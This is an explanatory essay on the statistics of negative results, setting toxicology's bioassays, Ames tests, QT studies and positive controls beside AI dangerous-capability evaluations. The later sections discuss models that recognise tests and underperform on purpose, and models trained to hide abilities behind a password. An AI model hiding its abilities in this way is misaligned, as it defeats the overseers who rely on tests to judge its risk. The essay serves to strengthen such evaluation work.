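This is below the usual 5% limit, so the result is significant. With four tumours the probability is 5.9%, so the result is negative. The study therefore detects a carcinogen only if at least five of the 50 treated animals get tumours. The binomial distribution gives the chance that fewer than five do.

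| True tumour rate in treated animals | Chance that the study misses it |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 2% |

A chemical that gives cancer to one animal in ten has a 43% chance of passing. The study has the conventional 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the true cancer rate is about 13% or higher.

A negative bioassay can also rule out less than the rule of three suggests. When none of the 50 treated animals has a tumour, the upper bound on the true rate is 6%. But a study with four tumours in the treated group and none in the controls is also negative, and the true rate could then be as high as 17%. A reader who sees only the word "negative" can't tell which result the study found.

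An increase in tumours is harder to detect when untreated animals also develop them. If 10 of the 50 controls have a tumour, at least 19 of the treated animals must have one for the result to be significant. A chemical that raises the true rate from 20% to 30%, the same ten-percentage-point increase as in the 10% row above, would then go undetected about 86% of the time. Melnick, Thayer and Bucher (2007), in *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis*, mention testicular tumours in one common strain of rat, which are so frequent in untreated animals that an increase is hard to detect.

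Researchers could detect rarer harms with bigger groups, but they would need far more animals. Even in very large groups, it takes five tumours against none to reach significance. To have an 80% chance of seeing five tumours, researchers need about 670 animals in each group if the true rate is 1%, and about 6,700 if it is 0.1%. *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws* (Manuppello and Willett, 2008) cites National Toxicology Program estimates that an ordinary bioassay already takes five years, uses 860 animals and costs $2–4 million.

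### Why toxicologists use high doses

Toxicologists can't afford to test thousands of animals, so they raise the dose to make the harm more common. If the tumour rate rises in proportion to the dose, a chemical that gives cancer to 0.1% of animals at an ordinary human exposure will give it to 20% at 200 times that exposure. A study with 50 animals per group would almost never detect the 0.1% rate, but it would detect the 20% rate 98% of the time.

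Melnick and colleagues explain that researchers first run shorter studies, of 4 to 13 weeks, to estimate the highest dose the animals can tolerate. They use this as the top dose in the cancer study and add groups at half that dose and at a quarter to a tenth of it. The lower doses help show how the effect changes with dose, and serve as a backup if the top dose kills too many animals.

One example is p-dichlorobenzene, an ingredient of some mothballs. Rats that inhaled it for 76 weeks and mice that inhaled it for 57 weeks showed no sign of cancer. When researchers put high doses directly into the stomachs of rats and mice for two years, male rats developed kidney tumours and mice developed liver tumours. The route, dose and duration all changed, so dose may not fully explain the different results. But someone who had only the inhalation studies would have called the chemical negative.

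High doses may cause tumours in ways that ordinary exposure wouldn't. Manuppello and Willett, who work for the animal rights group PETA, counted 259 substances with some evidence of carcinogenicity among more than 500 bioassays. The National Toxicology Program had classified only 89 of these as known or probable human carcinogens. Manuppello and Willett attribute many of the rest to near-toxic doses, which injure tissue and make the surviving cells divide faster. The gap between the two counts probably overstates the number of false alarms, since a substance can be missing from the Program's list because nobody has good human data on it. But if they are even partly right, testing at high doses strengthens negative results and makes positive ones less reliable.

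A high dose also doesn't help detect tumours that appear after the study ends. *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* (Huff, Jacobson and Davis, 2008) describes a two-year study of cadmium in rats that found no cancer and a 31-month study of the same strain that found lung tumours. The first study gave the cadmium by mouth, which may also have contributed to the difference. Power calculations are based on the assumption that any harm will appear during the study.

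### How little a clean benchmark shows about rare harms

AI evaluators often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or questions. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers, at least for prompts like these.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. The paper compares two possibilities, an unacceptable harm rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

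[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.05% is acceptable. A model with the higher rate is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77 times as likely to get a perfect score on 520 prompts as a model with the lower rate. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the model had the higher rate would still see a 16% chance after a perfect score.

To find how many prompts are enough, Kaur sets the likelihood ratio equal to a target τ and solves for n:

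n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

For p = 0.1%, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the exact formula gives 4,602 prompts and the approximation gives 4,605. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

| Unacceptable rate (acceptable rate is half) | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 20% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
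|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 1.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 16% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 19.6% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 20% | 460,514 |

A clean result on the same benchmark is good evidence against a common harm but very weak evidence against a rare one. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit and calculates that a clean result on a benchmark of that size could not even halve the odds of danger if the harm's rate is below about one in 72,000. Nobody has measured the rate for biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur does not claim that it is that low. If it is, developers need some other kind of evidence rather than a larger benchmark.

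These numbers depend on the rates being compared. It's hard to tell 0.1% from 0.05% by any method. If "acceptable" instead meant a rate of practically zero, 520 clean prompts would give a likelihood ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence but noticeably stronger than 0.77.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true at a failure rate of 1%, but it is less surprising than it sounds. At that rate a model should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the rate is lower.

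The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check it with a calculator. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measurements of them.

### Raising the dose for an AI model

Kaur's formula also covers testers who adapt their approach as they go. Its inputs are then how often the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Suppose a team of experts succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. That one failed campaign is as strong evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate in the table.

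Better tools, more attempts and skilled testers are the closest thing AI evaluators have to a high dose. They can turn a behaviour that shows up once in a thousand ordinary prompts into one that shows up most of the time, so a small number of tests is enough to find it.

It has a similar weakness. If the experts succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which means it lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by only a third. False positives hardly mattered in the earlier example, where the rate was 5%, but they matter a lot at 85%. Kaur therefore criticises developers who report only how often their attacks succeed. These percentages are illustrative. To get real ones, a developer would have to run the procedure on models known to have the capability and on models known to lack it.

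### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

Prompts are far cheaper than rats, so an AI evaluation can run many more trials than an animal study. The extra trials help detect rarer harms only if they are independent. Benchmark designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a number called the design effect:

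design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts, and ρ measures how similar responses within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the clustering directly.

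Toxicologists have long dealt with the same problem in litters. Littermates tend to respond alike, so ten rats from one litter provide less information than ten unrelated rats. Gift and colleagues suggest either analysing the data by mother or using a model that accounts for the similarity within litters.

AI developers don't always report enough for readers to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. On four of the prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses out of 1,640. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them.

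The same caution applies to adaptive testing, where an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, preferably with a different person.

### Testing for absence directly

In an ordinary bioassay, researchers start by assuming that the chemical has no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. A small, weak study is therefore more likely to come out negative. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reverses the starting assumption. Evaluators choose a threshold rate and assume that the model reaches it. They conclude that the capability is absent at that rate only if the model succeeds too rarely for the assumption to be plausible.

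When the model never succeeds, this approach is the rule of three in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials if the model succeeds once. A developer who runs only 50 trials can't declare the model safe at the 1% threshold, however badly the model does, so running too few trials no longer produces a reassuring result.

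The test also needs power, which here means the chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, the model will complete 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time. A developer whose model is slightly below the threshold therefore needs many more trials to show it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using a sequential test to reduce the number of trials. Evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it reaches one of two preset limits, one for "absent" and one for "present". When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Evaluators shouldn't do the same with an ordinary test, because if they check repeatedly and stop at the first result they like, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

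If a developer tests ten capabilities with a 5% error rate each, and the model is at the threshold on all of them, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each capability then needs about 530 clean trials instead of 299.

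Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. How serious this is depends on those thresholds, which developers usually describe in words, such as "significantly help" someone build a weapon. People can reasonably disagree about what success rate such wording implies, but a developer that never states a rate can't show that it ran enough trials.

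### How late a test might notice

AI systems also improve over time, so evaluators need to know how far past a threshold a system could get before a test detects it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a theoretical model of this in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. The model places dangers on a single scale from mild to severe, gives tests a sensitivity at each level, and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Because the model assumes that tests never detect a danger above the system's true level, the estimate can never be too high and will usually be too low.

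Suppose the sensitivity is a constant k, and the system has gone a distance d past the threshold. The probability that the tests have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−kd)

When a system crosses the threshold, d is zero and so is the probability of detection. That probability reaches 63% when kd = 1 and 95% when kd = 3, which is the same 3 as in the rule of three. If k is 1 for each level on the scale, a system has to be three levels past the threshold before evaluators have a 95% chance of detecting the crossing. If nobody has built tests for the levels above the threshold, k is zero there, and a system could keep improving undetected.

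Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers that may come later. Their model can't be used to estimate the delay in detection for any actual system, because it contains no measurements of real tests and real dangers don't fall neatly on one scale. But it does show that when a positive result follows a series of negative ones, the system may have crossed the threshold before several of those negative results.

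### When one success is enough

These calculations estimate a rate, such as harmful answers per prompt. For the most severe dangers, it often matters more whether a determined person could succeed once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. At the highest rate consistent with 520 clean prompts at 95% confidence, another 520 attempts give a 95% chance.

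A drug regulator can sometimes accept a side effect in one patient in 10,000, because the other 9,999 benefit and only that one is harmed. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon once in 10,000 attempts could harm people who never used it, and the person asking can keep trying. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may go better.

A low success rate is more reassuring when the user can't recognise a success. If a model breaks into a computer once in 1,000 attempts, the user knows at once which attempt worked and can easily discard the rest. If one of its 1,000 sets of instructions for growing a virus is right, the user has to find it by testing them in a laboratory, and each test may take weeks. Evaluators could therefore treat a 0.1% success rate as a serious warning for hacking and a much smaller one for biology. This difference would shrink if the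 model became good at picking out its own correct answers.

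## How can testers show that the test would have found the harm?

Sample-size calculations assume that every trial could have revealed the harm. Fifty tumour-free rats are no evidence of safety if the chemical broke down in the feed before they ate it. The same is true of 4,602 prompts that produced no harmful answers if a software fault cut off every answer after one word. Running more trials doesn't correct such mistakes. Toxicologists guard against them by also testing a substance they know to be harmful, using a high enough dose, and checking that the chemical under test reached the tissue it might damage.

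### How laboratories check a test for genetic damage

The Ames test is a cheap and common way to find out whether a chemical damages DNA. According to the OECD guideline *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* (2020), researchers use bacteria that can't make an amino acid they need. A chemical that causes mutations will sometimes reverse this defect, and a bacterium that can make the amino acid again grows into a colony. FDA's *Bacterial Reverse Mutation Test* says researchers count the colonies after two or three days and compare the count with that on plates that received only the solvent. If the chemical produces no extra colonies, the result is negative.

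A plate with few colonies could also mean that someone used the wrong strain or made a mistake with the growth medium. Laboratories therefore treat some plates with a positive control, a substance known to cause mutations. *Common Considerations for Genotoxicity Assessment of Nanomaterials* explains that this control shows the test system can produce the response being tested for. If the known mutagen produces no extra colonies, the negative result for the new chemical is uninformative.

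The dose matters too. *The Salmonella typhimurium reverse mutation assay*, a US regulation, requires at least five different amounts of the chemical, generally up to 5 milligrams per plate. A dose that poisons the bacteria can hide the mutations it causes, because dead bacteria don't form colonies. Researchers therefore look for signs of poisoning as well as for colonies.

Some chemicals attack DNA only after liver enzymes convert them into another form. Bacteria lack these enzymes, so researchers run the test both with and without them. This step can fail even when the positive control works. Scantox, a testing company, reports that the standard test is less sensitive to some nitrosamines, a group of impurities found in certain medicines. When a nitrosamine tests negative, FDA recommends a second test under enhanced conditions. Scantox's version uses more liver extract, from both rats and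 hamsters, and adds two nitrosamines as positive controls. The ordinary controls had shown that the test could detect ordinary mutagens, but not that it could detect nitrosamines.

When a test in live animals finds no harm, testers need to show that the substance reached the tissue they examined. In the micronucleus test, researchers dose rats or mice and look in the bone marrow for young red blood cells that contain stray fragments of DNA. Untreated animals also have some of these cells. *In vivo genotoxicity of Chios mastic gum*, a study of a Greek tree resin, cites records from one laboratory with an average of 2.6 per thousand in 360 untreated rats. A treated group with the same average could mean that the substance is harmless or that it never reached the marrow. International guidelines therefore call for evidence that it did, such as the level of the substance in the blood or signs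 of toxicity in the marrow.

Giving animals the highest dose they can tolerate helps show that a two-year cancer study would have found the harm. If those animals gain weight a little more slowly than the controls, researchers know the animals absorbed enough of the chemical to affect them.

### A pesticide study with a failed positive control

In 1998 a contract laboratory finished a study of chlorpyrifos, a widely used insecticide, for the manufacturer. Researchers gave the insecticide to pregnant rats and examined the brains and behaviour of the pups. The laboratory reported effects at the highest dose and none on the brain or behaviour at the two lower doses. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean obtained the full report under freedom of information laws and found several problems, which they describe in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018).

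The laboratory had used lead nitrate as its positive control. Lead harms the developing brain at very low doses, but the laboratory did not detect its effect on the pups' behaviour. The laboratory that found no behavioural effects from chlorpyrifos had therefore also failed to find a well-known harm.

Industry and contract-laboratory scientists replied in *Letter to the editor regarding "Safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"* that the positive control had probably failed because of the dose and the choice of lead nitrate rather than lead acetate. They pointed out that the lead did make the mothers ill and the litters smaller, which is good evidence that it got into the animals. But even if this explanation is right, the negative result remains unreliable, because a laboratory that picked a poor positive control still hasn't shown that it could detect damage to behaviour.

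The exposure was also questionable because it dropped at the stage that mattered most for a comparison with human fetuses. A rat's brain grows fastest after birth, while a human's grows fastest in the womb. The laboratory kept dosing the mothers while they nursed, but a parallel study had shown that little of the insecticide passed into the milk, and levels in the pups' blood fell substantially.

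Mie and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and found that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 8–11% shorter relative to brain weight at the two lower doses. EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019) lists the failed control among the study's limitations, but most of the experts EFSA consulted still accepted the effects the study found as relevant. These positions are consistent, because a failed positive control is a reason to distrust a study's negative results but much less of a reason to distrust its positive ones. If an insensitive test still finds an effect, the effect may be large.

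A positive control can't make up for a test that doesn't measure the relevant effects. EFSA's experts noted that standard guideline tests couldn't measure the effects most relevant to childhood leukaemia, because blood-forming stem cells are more sensitive than the cells normally tested and the tests don't expose these stem cells at the critical time. Researchers also can't always raise the dose. Chlorpyrifos blocks an enzyme that nerves need at such low doses that it limited how far researchers could raise the dose to look for damage to other organs.

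### How a heart-rhythm study rules out a small effect

Drug regulators have worked out these ideas most precisely for one side effect, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. The delay lengthens the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract until those chambers have reset. A long QT interval can lead to torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that is sometimes fatal. Several drugs have left the market because of it.

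The interval gets shorter when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct for heart rate. One common method is the Fridericia formula:

QTc = QT / ∛RR

Here RR is the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, RR is 0.8, so a measured QT of 380 milliseconds (ms) becomes a QTc of about 409 ms.

ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, sets the rules for testing drugs for these effects. Drugs that lengthen the average QTc by about 5 ms or less don't appear to cause torsade. Five milliseconds is only a little over 1% of the interval, and food, posture and time of day also affect the measurement. Developers therefore run a thorough QT study, usually in healthy volunteers. The study counts as negative only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below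 10 ms. A small or sloppy study produces a wide interval and fails, so the burden of proof is on the developer, much as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose for AI evaluations.

*Evaluation of the Effect of Momelotinib on Cardiac Repolarization* (Vlasakakis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports such a study of momelotinib, a drug for the bone marrow cancer myelofibrosis. Each of 48 volunteers took four treatments on separate days: the normal dose of 200 milligrams, four times that dose, a placebo, and the antibiotic moxifloxacin. Researchers recorded ECGs at ten time points after each treatment.

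They planned for at least 40 usable volunteers and expected measurements in the same person to vary with a standard deviation of 6.02 ms. A rough calculation shows what this implies. The standard error of the difference between drug and placebo is

6.02 × √(2/40) ≈ 1.35 ms

The upper confidence limit lies 1.645 standard errors, or 2.2 ms, above the measured difference. A drug therefore passes only if the measured difference stays below about 7.8 ms at every time point. A drug with a true effect of 10 ms at any of the ten time points has at most a 5% chance of passing. A drug with a true effect of 4.5 ms passes at any one time point more than 99% of the time, and the researchers calculated a 90% chance that it would pass the whole study. A drug whose effect peaks at 8 ms could still pass up to 44% of the time, so a negative study is much stronger evidence against a 10 ms effect than against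 an 8 ms one.

Momelotinib passed at all ten time points at both doses, and the measured QTc fell slightly. But a narrow confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If the volunteers had not swallowed their pills, or if a faulty program had misread every ECG in the same way, the measured difference would also have been close to zero, and the interval could have been just as narrow.

Testers include moxifloxacin to catch this kind of failure, because a single 400-milligram dose reliably lengthens the QTc by 5–10 ms. Vlasakakis and colleagues required the lower end of a 98% confidence interval for its effect to exceed 5 ms at one or more time points, and it did three and four hours after the dose. In *The effects of apremilast on the QTc interval in healthy male volunteers*, moxifloxacin lengthened the interval by an average of 6.0 to 9.3 ms between one and four hours after the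 dose, while the average effect of apremilast, the drug under test, never reached 1 ms. In *A randomized, placebo-controlled repeat-dose thorough QT study of inhaled loxapine*, researchers detected moxifloxacin's effect at 9 of 12 time points, and the highest upper confidence limit for loxapine's effect was 6.31 ms.

### What makes a good positive control

ICH (2015) requires a QT study to show that its control drug really lengthens the QT interval and that the study could have detected an effect of about 5 ms. A control with a very large effect meets only the first requirement. If it lengthens the interval by 40 ms, even a very crude study would detect the change, so the result doesn't show whether the study could have detected 5 ms. ICH suggests that researchers using such a control check whether they can still detect its effect when it is small, during the hours when it is building up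 or wearing off.

The control's effect should also have roughly its usual size and timing. If moxifloxacin normally lengthens the QT interval by 9 ms at its peak and the study measures only 4 ms, the study is probably underestimating the test drug's effect as well.

Developers can claim much less from the same data if the study had no positive control. ICH is reluctant to conclude from such a study that a drug has no effect. If the upper confidence limit on the effect is below 10 ms, ICH says only that a true average effect as large as 20 ms is unlikely.

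A high dose can sometimes replace the positive control. Under E14, developers should test well above the exposure expected in patients if this is safe. According to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*, developers can omit the positive control if they analyse the relation between drug level and QTc and the volunteers' exposure reaches twice the highest level likely in patients, including those with failing kidneys or livers and those taking interacting drugs. If the drug has no effect at double the worst-case exposure, it matters less that the study is slightly insensitive.

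Researchers have to measure exposure to the drug rather than infer it from the dose. In the momelotinib study, four times the normal dose produced only 1.8 times the normal peak level in the blood, because the body absorbs proportionally less at high doses or handles the drug differently. This peak was still higher than the levels seen in patients with organ impairment or drug interactions, but judging by dose alone would have overestimated the safety margin by more than a factor of two.

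Positive controls also make it easier to adopt new tools. Continuous ECG recorders replaced older machines in these studies without formal validation, because researchers could see that the new recorders detected the control's effect. AI testing tools change every few months, and a good control would let evaluators check a new one almost at once.

### Finding a model's best performance

These safeguards have fairly close equivalents in AI testing.

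| Possible reason for a false negative | Check in toxicology | Check in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too low | Highest tolerated dose, or a multiple of the exposure in patients | Model without refusals, fine-tuning, better tools, more attempts |
| Substance never reached its target | Level in blood, or toxicity in the marrow | Transcripts that show a real attempt at the task |
| Test can't detect the effect | Known mutagen, or moxifloxacin | Model known to have the capability |

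Refusals are the easiest problem to see. A model that could answer 72% of a set of dangerous questions correctly but refuses seven out of eight will score about 9%. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured how far refusals can lower a model's score below its actual ability. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer almost all of them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

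OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. A tester who used only the dangerous requests could easily have concluded that o1 had much less knowledge of chemistry. The exact numbers matter less than the difference between the two tests' results, because 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers and these models date from 2024.

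The low-refusal versions that some developers keep for testing avoid this problem only if they no longer refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of some Claude models without stating how often it refused. Removing refusals might also damage a model's other abilities, just as too high a dose can kill the bacteria before they show mutations. Bowen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3 models to comply with requests. The models then refused much less and kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

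Tools can make an even larger difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of buffer overflows, software flaws that attackers can use to take control of a program. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. In its Naptime project, Google's Project Zero security team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

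The original testers could have run the benchmark a thousand more times and still estimated 5%, only more precisely. A fourteenfold gain on one narrow task isn't typical, and Barnett and Thiergart describe steadier improvements on other benchmarks. They tentatively suggest that newer models may depend less on scaffolding because developers train them to use tools from the start. But evaluators can't know in advance which of their tests understate a model's ability by as much as the original test did.

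Outside evaluators often can't test at the full dose. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually get limited access, and for days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access, ranging from only sending prompts and reading answers to inspecting the model's internal calculations and fine-tuning it. More time also helps, because evaluators can fix a broken test and run it again. Wider access increases the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards common in other industries can address most of these problems.

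### Positive controls for AI evaluations

An evaluator who wants a positive control needs a model that has the capability. A much stronger model is a poor choice for the same reason as the drug that adds 40 ms. If the threshold is a 20% success rate and the control succeeds 95% of the time, a badly flawed test could still detect the capability. A better control would succeed about 20–25% of the time when the test works properly. Evaluators who have only a strong model could copy ICH's approach and weaken that model, for example by taking away some of its tools or time until it performs near the threshold.

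Testers should also know what score to expect from the control model. If it normally solves 22% of the tasks but solves only 6% in the new setup, something in the setup is lowering scores, and the new model's low score can't count as a negative finding.

For some dangers, no available model has the relevant capability. Researchers can then create a control by training an ability into a model and teaching the model to hide it unless, for example, the prompt contains a password. Other researchers, who don't know the password, try to bring the ability out. To make the test fair, an outside organisation could give them a mixture of models with and without hidden abilities.

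Even with 20 specially trained models, this would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If testers found the hidden ability in 18 of them, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. With the earlier 20% starting chance of danger and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result would leave a 2.6% chance of danger if the catch rate is 90%, and 7.8% if it is 68%.

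As with nitrosamines, a test may detect its positive control and still miss the danger. An ability that researchers recently added to a model may be easier to bring out than one the model picked up during its original training. Detecting a hacking ability is also little evidence that a test can detect help with biology. ICH suggests that developers consider a control from the same chemical class as their drug if that class has known QT effects. AI evaluators would likewise do well to choose controls from the same field as the danger.

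### Reading the transcripts

A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. The test computer may crash, the time limit may be too short, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer because of its format. These failures get the same score as failures caused by a lack of ability, so testers have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to tell them apart.

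Suppose a model fails all 50 runs of a task, but the transcripts show that the software crashed in 30 of them. Only the other 20 count as failures by the model, so the upper bound on its success rate rises from about 6% to 14%. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends asking each question in several ways, since a model may fail because of the phrasing.

ICH's rules for reading ECGs would transfer well to AI evaluation. ICH recommends using a few skilled readers who don't know which treatment a volunteer received, and measuring how often they disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. AI evaluators could mix the new model's transcripts with the control's and remove the model names. They could also write down in advance what counts as an irrelevant failure.

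### Can an evaluation set an upper limit on ability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test computer can do at least that much. If a model fails, better prompts, tools or further training might still make it succeed, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found its best performance. A model might even learn a missing skill from information in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities" and that more thorough testing can't solve this within the current approach.

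Bowen and colleagues accept that scores are lower bounds and recommend that policymakers leave a conservative safety margin. This is sensible, but the margin has to be large enough. A margin that allowed for a doubling of the score would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that to judge the risk of misuse, evaluators need to know what attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. If skilled evaluators can't get dangerous help from a model that doesn't refuse requests, even with fine-tuning and a large budget, an amateur with the public version probably can't either. The evaluators' test is equivalent to a higher dose than the amateur will ever reach.

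This supports a limited claim, such as "people with these resources and today's tools are unlikely to obtain this capability." Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations don't support even that claim. To support it, they argue, evaluators must think of every important route to harm and be better than the attackers at using the model. Evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. They also may not match a government with secret expertise.

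Toxicologists also make bounded claims. A negative QT study covers average effects in healthy volunteers up to a certain level of the drug in the blood. It doesn't certify the drug as safe, and mainly means that later trials need only routine ECGs. So a negative result can still be useful without an absolute upper limit. For AI, though, the highest plausible exposure rises as attackers get better tools, so a bounded claim, like any negative result for a model, should count for only a limited time.

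Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Evaluators who outperform human attackers may still miss this harm, because the system might be better at using its own abilities than any evaluator is at bringing them out. Fine-tuning can help bring out a skill when people have examples to train on, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

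### When the model recognises the test

A model may also notice that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and fail on purpose, like the hacking system that Balesni and colleagues imagine. The momelotinib study doesn't show evaluators how to handle this. Its volunteers knew when they were taking moxifloxacin, but that hardly mattered because people can't easily shorten their own QT interval deliberately.

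A model that recognises a test but still tries its best gives a valid result. If it fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test, the effect on its score depends on how often that happens. Suppose such a model could solve half of the tasks. If it recognises the test in one run out of five, its score drops from 50% to 40%, and evaluators will still see a serious capability, but if it does so in 19 runs out of 20, its score drops to 2.5%.

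Access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the number of runs in which it mentions one is only a minimum for the number in which it noticed. Evaluators can also audit a model for deliberate underperformance, but an audit that finds none is itself a negative result and needs evidence that it would have caught the problem.

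Ordinary positive controls don't help much when models may hide their ability. Suppose evaluators have used controls that try their best to confirm that an evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models that do the same. If half of all dangerous models would recognise the test and hide their ability completely, the true catch rate is 45%. A negative result then leaves a 12.6% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.6%, yet every control still gives the expected result. Controls trained to hide their ability are closer to the real problem, but researchers choose how those models hide it, and a model that learned to do so without anyone's intention might do it differently.

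Blinding is probably the most useful idea to borrow. In a QT study, the people who read the ECGs don't know who took what. In an AI evaluation, the model should be unable to detect that it is being tested, so its tasks would have to look like ordinary work, including untidy files and occasional typos. This gets harder as models improve, because a model that can find a flaw in a company's software may also be able to find signs that a task is a test.

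## Can no-effect levels and safety factors be used for AI models?

Even a study sensitive enough to detect a harm covers only the animals and doses tested. Regulators have to set a limit for people, who may take smaller doses for decades and who differ from rats and from each other. They usually start with a dose that caused no visible harm in animals and divide it by a safety factor, most often 100, as with aspartame.

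AI developers face a similar gap between testing and what happens after release, because attackers may spend more money, use better tools or try for longer. Some developers therefore leave a margin between a model's test results and the level of ability that worries them. Whether this works depends on what the margin measures and how quickly progress shrinks it.

### How toxicologists find a no-effect level

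The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which researchers saw no significant adverse effect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), which sets out EFSA's method for finding safe doses, explains why the NOAEL isn't necessarily a dose without effects. Any effect at that dose was too small for the study to detect, and a weak study can miss quite large effects.

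Suppose a chemical harms 5% of animals given 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, 20% of those given 30, and 60% of those given 100, while no untreated animals show the same harm. The researchers, who don't know these rates, compare each dosed group with the untreated controls using the Fisher exact test at the usual 5% significance level.

With 10 animals in each group, at least four in a dosed group must show harm for the difference from the controls to be significant. Researchers will typically see harm in two animals at a dose of 30, which isn't enough, and in six at a dose of 100. The NOAEL is therefore 30, and about 83% of studies of this size will produce that result.

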